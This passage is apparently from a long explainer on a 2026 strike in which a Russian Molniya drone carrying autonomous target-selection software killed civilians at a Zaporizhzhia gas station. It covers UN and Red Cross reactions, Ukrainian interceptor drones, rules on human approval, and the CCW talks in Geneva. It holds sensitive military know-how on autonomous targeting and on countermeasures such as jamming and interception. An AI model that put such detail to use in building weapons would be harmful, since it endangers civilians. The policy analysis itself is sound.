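The Zaporizhzhia deaths are the best documented partly because the drone came down on ground Ukraine held, so Ukrainian investigators could collect wreckage, and hospitals and officials could identify the victims. In Libya the UN's experts were mostly working from abroad, and near Bakhmut the dead lay on the Russian side of the front. The order in which such cases become public may therefore have little to do with when they happened.

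The safest claim is that the gas station strike is the first publicly documented case in which civilians died in an attack by a Russian drone that carried software for choosing its own target. I say "carried" rather than "used" because the drone may have hit the wall before the software had selected anything. Extending the claim to all countries' drones might be justified, since none of the earlier candidates involves a documented civilian death, but the claim would then cover drones whose wreckage no one has examined.

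## How did officials, experts and Ukraine's forces respond?

Ukrainian units began shooting down autonomous Molniyas about two months before the Times report appeared on 24 August, and before most people had heard of the gas station strike. The report mainly set off a public debate among UN officials, academics and campaigners, few of whom seem to have known more about the drone than the newspaper had published.

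### Reactions to the Times report

The starkest warning from a Ukrainian official came in the report itself, from Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defenses. "This is a risk for the whole world," he said, adding that in a few years people would be living in a "Terminator" movie. According to dev.ua, he insisted that he was not joking, because machines were now making decisions about strikes. Minaiev knows these drones better than almost anyone who has spoken about them publicly, but he has no special knowledge of how fast they will spread to other wars.

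People had already chosen the gas station as the target, and the drone's software had no information about the law. Semafor reported that analysts saw the strike as crossing a dangerous threshold, with machines left to interpret the laws of war and decide what counts as a legitimate target, but this overstates what the software did.

On 25 August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a three-year-old appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. The appeal probably wasn't a reply to the Times report, since two large organizations rarely agree on a joint text overnight and both were already trying to influence a November conference in Geneva. Keaten (2026) notes in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that neither organization had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*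 also refers to "unconfirmed reports".

Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". By that definition, the Zaporizhzhia drone may not have crossed the line even if the investigators are right, because they think it was looking for propane tanks. If their manufacturer's account is true, the quadcopters near Bakhmut did cross it.

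On 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that he was horrified by the reports and joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons "that can take lives without human involvement". This went further than the joint appeal, which had stopped short of a blanket ban. Türk was relying on press reports, and his office does not appear to have investigated the strike. According to UN News and Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), he placed the deaths in August, the month of the Times report. Reuters said it had not verified the reports.

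Russia's diplomatic mission did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and no Russian official appears to have responded to the findings since. No American official seems to have commented on the strike, although the drone's computer was an American product.

### Researchers and campaigners

Several academics used the strike to argue for new rules. In an article that Asia Times republished in late summer, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor in Utrecht, argued that machines can't make the judgments the laws of war require. They wrote that proportionality remains a judgment about a particular situation, even if armies put numbers on it. They also argued that data from real wars is scarce and rarely covers the variety of situations a weapon will face, so many systems will probably work badly.

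Schwarz and Dorsey also pointed out that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its own legal obligations, in response to the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable because enemies will build them. That is correct, but it doesn't help an army whose piloted drones keep losing their radio links. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will lead armies to abandon targeting by humans completely.

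A few days before the November conference, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argued in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international law governs human decisions and so does not cover weapons whose software responds to its surroundings in ways nobody can fully trace. He cited both Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia. His argument fits Bakhmut better, because software there reportedly picked out people. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose a civilian site in advance, and existing law already covers that decision.

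The peace campaigner Steve Staples wrote that the Molniya's developers had trained it on infrastructure and that "nothing stops the next one from being trained on people." This is technically feasible, since YOLOv5, the program these drones reportedly use, is available in a pre-trained version that already has a label for people.

Care2's petition to the United Nations, *An AI-Powered Drone Picked Its Own Target and Killed Three Innocent People*, had 19,273 signatures at one count. It asks for a treaty against weapons that select and kill people without human control. Like the red line in the joint appeal, that wording might not cover a drone that was searching for a tank and killed the people next to it.

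### The OECD's two entries

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry on the strike, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, has a summary labelled "AI generated". According to the summary, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". This conflicts with the Ukrainian investigators' account, in which people selected the station and the drone hit a building beside it. The page has a disclaimer that its contents are not the official view of the OECD or its members.

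A second machine-generated entry, OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), covers Türk's speech. It is also classified as an "AI Incident", on the grounds that AI drones had killed civilians. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries to count deadly incidents could therefore count these three deaths twice. The entries are useful for finding news coverage, but they add no evidence about the strike.

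### Why Ukraine turned to interceptor drones

Many Ukrainians near the front carry small receivers that warn them when a drone's video signal is close. Neither these receivers nor jammers work against a drone with no radio link, so defenders have to find and destroy the aircraft itself.

Euromaidan Press cites Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that the autonomous Molniya reflects little radar energy and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost overhead. Its low speed helps them somewhat. At 80 km/h, a Molniya that radar detects 3 km away takes about two and a quarter minutes to arrive, during which a crew has to identify it, launch an interceptor and catch up with it.

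On 9 July, three days after the gas station strike, Euromaidan Press reported that the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, had announced that Ukraine had shot down an autonomous Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, the first confirmed case. The crews used AIR and Bullet interceptors, which are small, fast drones that ram other drones or explode beside them. The Ukrainian company General Cherry makes both models. The first interceptions apparently happened in late June, so Ukraine had a weapon that could stop these drones before the strike. It probably didn't have enough warning that day, or enough interceptors in the right place.

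Even when interceptors work, each destroys one drone at most, so defenders need at least six to stop a group of six Molniyas, and more if some miss. A jammer, by contrast, can disrupt every radio-controlled drone within range and be used again the next day.

It is unclear how often the defenders succeed. According to Euromaidan Press, interceptors of these types accounted for 43% of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down in March 2026. That figure leaves out the drones that got through, and nearly all of those shot down were presumably piloted. Ukraine does not appear to have published an interception rate for the autonomous version. Attacks on the city's gas stations continued into August despite the interceptors.

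Ukraine has also been automating the interceptors. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, announced that a new model had destroyed a Shahed in a combat test in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that it automated 95% of the work from launch to impact. An operator still selects the target, and the interceptor then guides itself, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. The interceptor's developers went from prototype to combat in less than a year, with support from Brave1, the government's program for new military technology. A Shahed is much bigger than a Molniya, though, so the test doesn't show that the interceptor could find the smaller drone.

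### Ukraine's lag in production

Beskrestnov was advising Ukraine's defense minister in July and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy by September. In an interview that month with the Ukrainian technology site DOU, he said that Russia's advantage was its use of series-produced autonomous drones, while Ukraine had not managed to scale up its prototypes. At its current pace, Russia could put such systems on thousands or even tens of thousands of drones, according to *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*.

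Besides Ukraine's lack of a drone as cheap as the Molniya, he pointed to different priorities. Ukraine's neural network specialists had concentrated on searching reconnaissance pictures for hidden Russian equipment, while Russian developers put their networks on attack drones.

Beskrestnov's job is to push for new technology, so he has some reason to stress the gap. Others have described target recognition as routine in Ukraine's forces, and the Defense Ministry has praised the AI on its mid-range drones. These accounts and his can both be true if Ukrainian software usually recognizes targets and a person then approves the attack. dev.ua has reported that two Ukrainian companies, The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, are hiring hundreds of specialists to make AI drones and that production is growing fast. Ukraine could therefore catch up in numbers while keeping a pilot involved.

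According to Gwara Media's summary of the interview, he predicts that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia and make satellite navigation impossible there, as it already is over much of Ukraine. Ukraine's long-range drones will then need another way to find their targets.

### Does a person still have to approve each strike?

Ukraine apparently has an official ban on fully autonomous targeting, which the drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants it to relax. Ukraine does not seem to have published a detailed rule comparable to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell who can grant exceptions or whether approving an area, rather than a specific target, is ever enough.

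Practice in early 2025 was cautious, mostly because the technology was immature. Kateryna Bondar, who had worked in Ukraine's Defense Ministry before joining CSIS, told Nover at the time that full autonomy was "really far" from deployment at the front (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). But Kokhanovskyy says the Bakhmut test had taken place the year before, and Ukraine has since acknowledged its tests in Crimea. The ban may allow tests, or people may still have approved the targets that the software selected in Crimea.

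A ban could explain part of the production lag, since manufacturers have little reason to build tens of thousands of drones if the army is not allowed to use them as designed. Beskrestnov did not mention this, and there is no public evidence of how much it matters.

Some Ukrainians doubt that an invaded country should have to defend its use of AI, a question that UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* addresses. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, proposes a compromise in which commanders choose a tested program and set where, and for how long, a drone may use it, with stricter limits where the risks are higher. It argues that approving every strike requires a working link, time to decide and an attentive operator, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

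Under such a system, commanders might allow a lot of autonomy in an empty belt of land along the front and very little in a city. But the Russians who planned the gas station strike reportedly also chose a program and a place, so the proposal would protect civilians only if commanders drew the map honestly and someone checked it.

Ukraine has not announced any change to its approval rule since the Times report. If it relaxes the rule, interceptors would be the easiest place to start, because the drones they target carry no people. The Ukrainian company F-Drones has already built a fully autonomous interceptor, according to dev.ua.

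### Did the report change any policy?

There is no public sign that the Times report led to a new order, purchase or rule in Ukraine or elsewhere. Most practical steps came before it. Ukraine was using General Cherry's interceptors against Molniyas by March. By early July, the company had agreed to make the Bullet in New Hampshire with a partner and had reached the final stage of a Pentagon competition for cheap drones that can withstand jamming.

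A month before the strike, the White House had also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, so a revision published that autumn would not necessarily be a response to the strike. Similarly, Nvidia's promise to act against customers who break export rules repeated what the company had told reporters in 2025.

The newspaper's August report may have had effects that are not yet visible. Ukraine would have good reason to keep new countermeasures secret, and military purchases take months to become public. But Ukrainian commanders already knew about the autonomous Molniya from the wreckage and from Beskrestnov's warnings before the strike. The report was new mostly to diplomats, researchers and the public abroad.

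## What did the Geneva talks decide, and did the strike affect them?

By the time of the gas station strike, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for twelve years. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the talks agreed to have experts write an international instrument on such weapons and report back in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. Campaigners and journalists had used the strike to argue for new rules, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position.

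### How the CCW makes rules

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which countries add a separate protocol for each type of weapon they want to ban or restrict. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. Supporters of this system often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. That protocol had 111 members in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on the conference's adopted final document.

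The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This rule gives military powers a reason to keep taking part, since nobody can outvote them there, but it also lets any one of them block a treaty that has broad support.

The parties held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and consists largely of diplomats. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let countries that wanted a treaty work on the same text as countries that did not. A Dutch diplomat called the wording "a carefully crafted formula"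 in a briefing to other UN members (Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September, eleven days after the Times reported on the strike. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to endorse the group's report and what the group should do next. Endorsement was easy because every country in the group had already accepted the report, so most of the argument was about whether to negotiate a protocol next.

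### What the experts had agreed

In the September text, the experts affirmed that the laws of war, including their existing prohibitions, apply to autonomous weapons, but they did not list any banned weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross wrote that they had failed to agree on specific prohibitions or restrictions. It named two bans that were still missing, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behavior users can't predict. The second ban had wide support but was not in the final version.

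At a September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made, but considered the report a good enough basis for negotiations.

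The experts' description of a lethal autonomous weapon is the most useful part for judging the Zaporizhzhia drone. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Their *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had similar wording. The description excludes weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target, or group of targets, and on the timing.

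Before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out how it understood this passage. A United Nations transcript, made by speech-recognition software, records three points that matter for the Molniya:

- The description depends on what a system can do. The drone could therefore qualify even if it hit the wall before its software had selected anything.
- The designers' purpose and the weapon's primary function don't matter, and one part of the passage concerns the weapon's effects. A drone built to find propane tanks thus seems to count as "lethal" if it can kill the people near them.
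- A weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and it determines for itself which objects in that class to attack. It falls outside the description if they have identified a particular group themselves, such as one formation.

If the software was looking for propane tanks in general, the drone fits the experts' description. Russia could answer, as it could under the Pentagon's definition, that its planners had chosen a specific group of tanks, those at one station, but there is no account of the planners identifying those tanks themselves.

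The experts also listed ways for people to keep control of these weapons. The table compares the main methods with what investigators and news outlets have reported about the drone.

| What the experts called for | The drone in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Use under a responsible human chain of command | Probably met, since a Russian military crew presumably launched it |
| Suitable limits on the types of target, area, duration and scale of the operation | Largely met on paper: a short list of objects, one station, and a battery that lasts about 40 minutes |
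| A way to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible | Apparently not met, because the drone had no radio link |
| An understanding of how the weapon will behave in different circumstances | Doubtful, because Russia was still testing it |
| Precautions against biased data and too much trust in the machine | Unknown |
| Human responsibility, which nobody can transfer to a machine | Unaffected in principle, but nobody has publicly identified the people |

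These measures would have done little to prevent the attack. They help keep a weapon within the limits its users set, and the users reportedly chose a gas station as the target. Even the missing radio link might not break the rule, since Russia could argue that Ukrainian jamming made a link unfeasible.

The two bans the Red Cross wants might not have covered the drone either. It was reportedly looking for tanks, so a ban on weapons that target people would not have applied. A ban on unpredictable weapons might have applied if the crews knew that the drone often lost its way or picked the wrong objects, but nobody outside Russia knows how it performed in tests. The rule most likely to have covered this strike is one that keeps autonomous weapons away from places where civilians gather. But Russia would have had to accept that rule, and it was probably breaking existing law by attacking the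 station.

### What governments wanted

At the September preparatory meeting, about two weeks after the Times report, Russia's delegate said that the country's position "remains unchanged": the laws of war already apply in full, and nobody had given convincing reasons for additional bans or restrictions. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. Russia accepts that human control is important, but it wants each country to decide what form that control takes. Under a standard that loose, Russia could say that a crew controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone by entering its destination before launch.

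In a paper dated 4 November, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. It argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first version would be ready by the end of 2029, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

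Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also opposed binding rules, according to two EU diplomats interviewed by Politico and cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accounts of the conference don't give Israel's reasons. Turkey had explained in September that it didn't want the experts' text to become a step toward a binding treaty, or "control" to mean constant, direct control at every stage of an attack. It also didn't want the text to be read as a duty to share source code or training data.

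China's position was less clear. It welcomed the experts' report, said it supported the continuous development of rules, and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. These statements are compatible with either a treaty or many more years of talks.

Ukraine's position is even less clear. In November 2025 it endorsed the European Union's *Working paper* (2025), which reaffirmed support for the laws of war and urged more countries to join the CCW. Accounts of the 2026 conference don't mention a Ukrainian statement about the strike. Ukraine may not want strict rules, even though its civilians were the victims, because it is developing its own autonomous drones and has tested them in Crimea.

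Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for the fastest route to a treaty. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, and argued that countries could settle their remaining differences while negotiating. Austria had warned in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The Red Cross also wanted binding rules within a year. France and Germany took intermediate positions, with France proposing a document with binding and non-binding parts and Germany an "international instrument".

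Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argued on more practical grounds that the conference was the time to act. The experts' mandate was running out, and more than 70 countries, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, so the delegates continued informally, without observers such as the European Union, which Russia had kept out. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the existing protocols were working.

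*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his reporting on the closed meetings is secondhand, but other outlets confirm the main points.

A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon a draft appeared that called for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step. They first accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions" that would presumably be a protocol, and then accepted dropping that presumption.

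At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft called for the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their position because they feared going home with nothing.

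In its final document, the conference asked the experts to specify which rules of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should carry out those rules. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In their report, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also formally endorsed the September text.

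| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

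The decision combines the deadline from the third proposal with the number of meeting days the United States proposed. The experts will therefore have 20 days for the whole instrument, although they needed 30 just to agree on its elements. They will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September.

### Progress or collapse?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press story that quotes her, opens by saying that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". Mills (2026)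 used the word "collapse" in the headline *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

They judged the same result by different standards. It is progress compared with the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to collect elements for an instrument. The experts now have to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three, and make a recommendation on its legal force, a question everyone could avoid under the earlier wording.

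The outcome is a failure compared with what most countries had asked for. Guterres wanted treaty negotiations under way by the end of 2026, and nearly 100 countries had spoken in favor of negotiating a binding ban, according to Ziegler's summary of a Swissinfo report. These countries got a verb already in the 2021 mandate and a process that Russia or the United States can stop at any point. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

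Switzerland chaired the conference and Nakamitsu is responsible for the UN's disarmament work, so both had reason to present the result as a success. Campaigners who want to move the talks elsewhere have reason to stress how badly the CCW works.

The talks ended with an agreement, dates and a budget, so "collapse" is too strong. The second half of Mills's headline is, if anything, too optimistic, because no one has promised a treaty for 2028. The experts are due to report that year. If they recommend a protocol, the parties still have to adopt it by consensus, and governments then have to ratify it.

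### Who brought up the strike?

The clearest example from October is Hindustan Times' explainer *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), published on the 24th. Its headline continues "No treaty covers weapons like it yet", and according to its summary, 128 countries would meet in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

In the November article, Castellanos-Jankiewicz also used the strike to argue for new rules. Both articles brought the strike into the public debate about the Geneva talks, but neither was a statement by a government taking part in them.

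References during the conference were vaguer. Stanciuc reports that campaigners said armies had already tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza. According to Mills, supporters of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These mentions of Ukraine could refer to the Zaporizhzhia strike, but they could equally refer to Bakhmut or to the many piloted drones with some AI on board. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told the Associated Press that "these weapons enable atrocities" but did not say which ones he meant.

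None of the accounts of the conference quotes a delegate mentioning the gas station strike. Someone may have done so in the closed meetings, where the important bargaining took place. Reporters also choose which remarks to print, and a story about Saturday's deal could easily have left out a mention of Zaporizhzhia in a long speech on Tuesday.

### Did it change anyone's vote?

Guterres and the Red Cross first made their joint appeal three years before the strike, and campaigners had been asking for a ban since before the first CCW meeting. The strike gave them a new example, but the timing casts doubt on the machine-written summary in the OECD monitor, which says that the killings had "prompted urgent calls for an international ban".

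Support for negotiations had also been growing for some time. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots already counted more than 70 in a paper it wrote before the experts' last session. The Times report could have influenced at most the last few countries to join.

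Nearly 100 countries spoke in favor of a binding ban in November, more than had endorsed the experts' draft. This doesn't necessarily mean support had grown again, because some countries that want a ban may never have endorsed the draft. The strike could have persuaded a few governments, but so could the renewed appeal from Guterres, Pope Leo's support for it, or the fact that a decision was due.

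Under the consensus rule, the strike could have changed the result only by moving a country that was blocking negotiations, and none of them seems to have moved. The United States wrote in November, after months of publicity about the strike, that nobody had demonstrated a need for new limits. Russia, which objected most and whose forces had launched the drone, said its position was the same. If its diplomats had accepted the strike as a reason for a treaty, they would have come close to admitting that the Ukrainian investigators were right.

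A weaker effect is harder to rule out. Without the strike, supporters of a treaty might have settled for even less, or settled sooner. Showing this would require evidence from inside a delegation, such as instructions from its government or a diplomat's own account, and none is public.

### The route through the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a draft resolution that called on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

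Voting for the draft did not commit the 163 governments to joining a treaty. The draft referred to an "instrument", so governments that preferred a non-binding document could also vote for it. It also sent the matter back to the CCW, where two of the five opponents helped weaken the mandate three weeks later.

The Assembly could instead open negotiations itself. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Governments have also negotiated outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after the CCW had produced little on either.

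Løvold thinks that countries serious about rules for these weapons will now have to look outside the CCW. Russia argues that discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. 日本時事新聞 objects that a treaty without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbors'. Ukraine would face the same problem. If it joined a treaty without Russia, the treaty would limit Ukraine's drones but put no new obligation on the people who launched the Molniya.

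Supporters of the mine ban heard the same objection, since neither Russia nor the United States signed it. They replied that a widely accepted ban makes a weapon embarrassing to use and harder to buy, even for countries outside the treaty. This worked to some extent for mines, which have one obvious form. It would be harder with a drone like the Molniya, because the autonomous version looks much like the piloted one and hobbyists can buy its computer.
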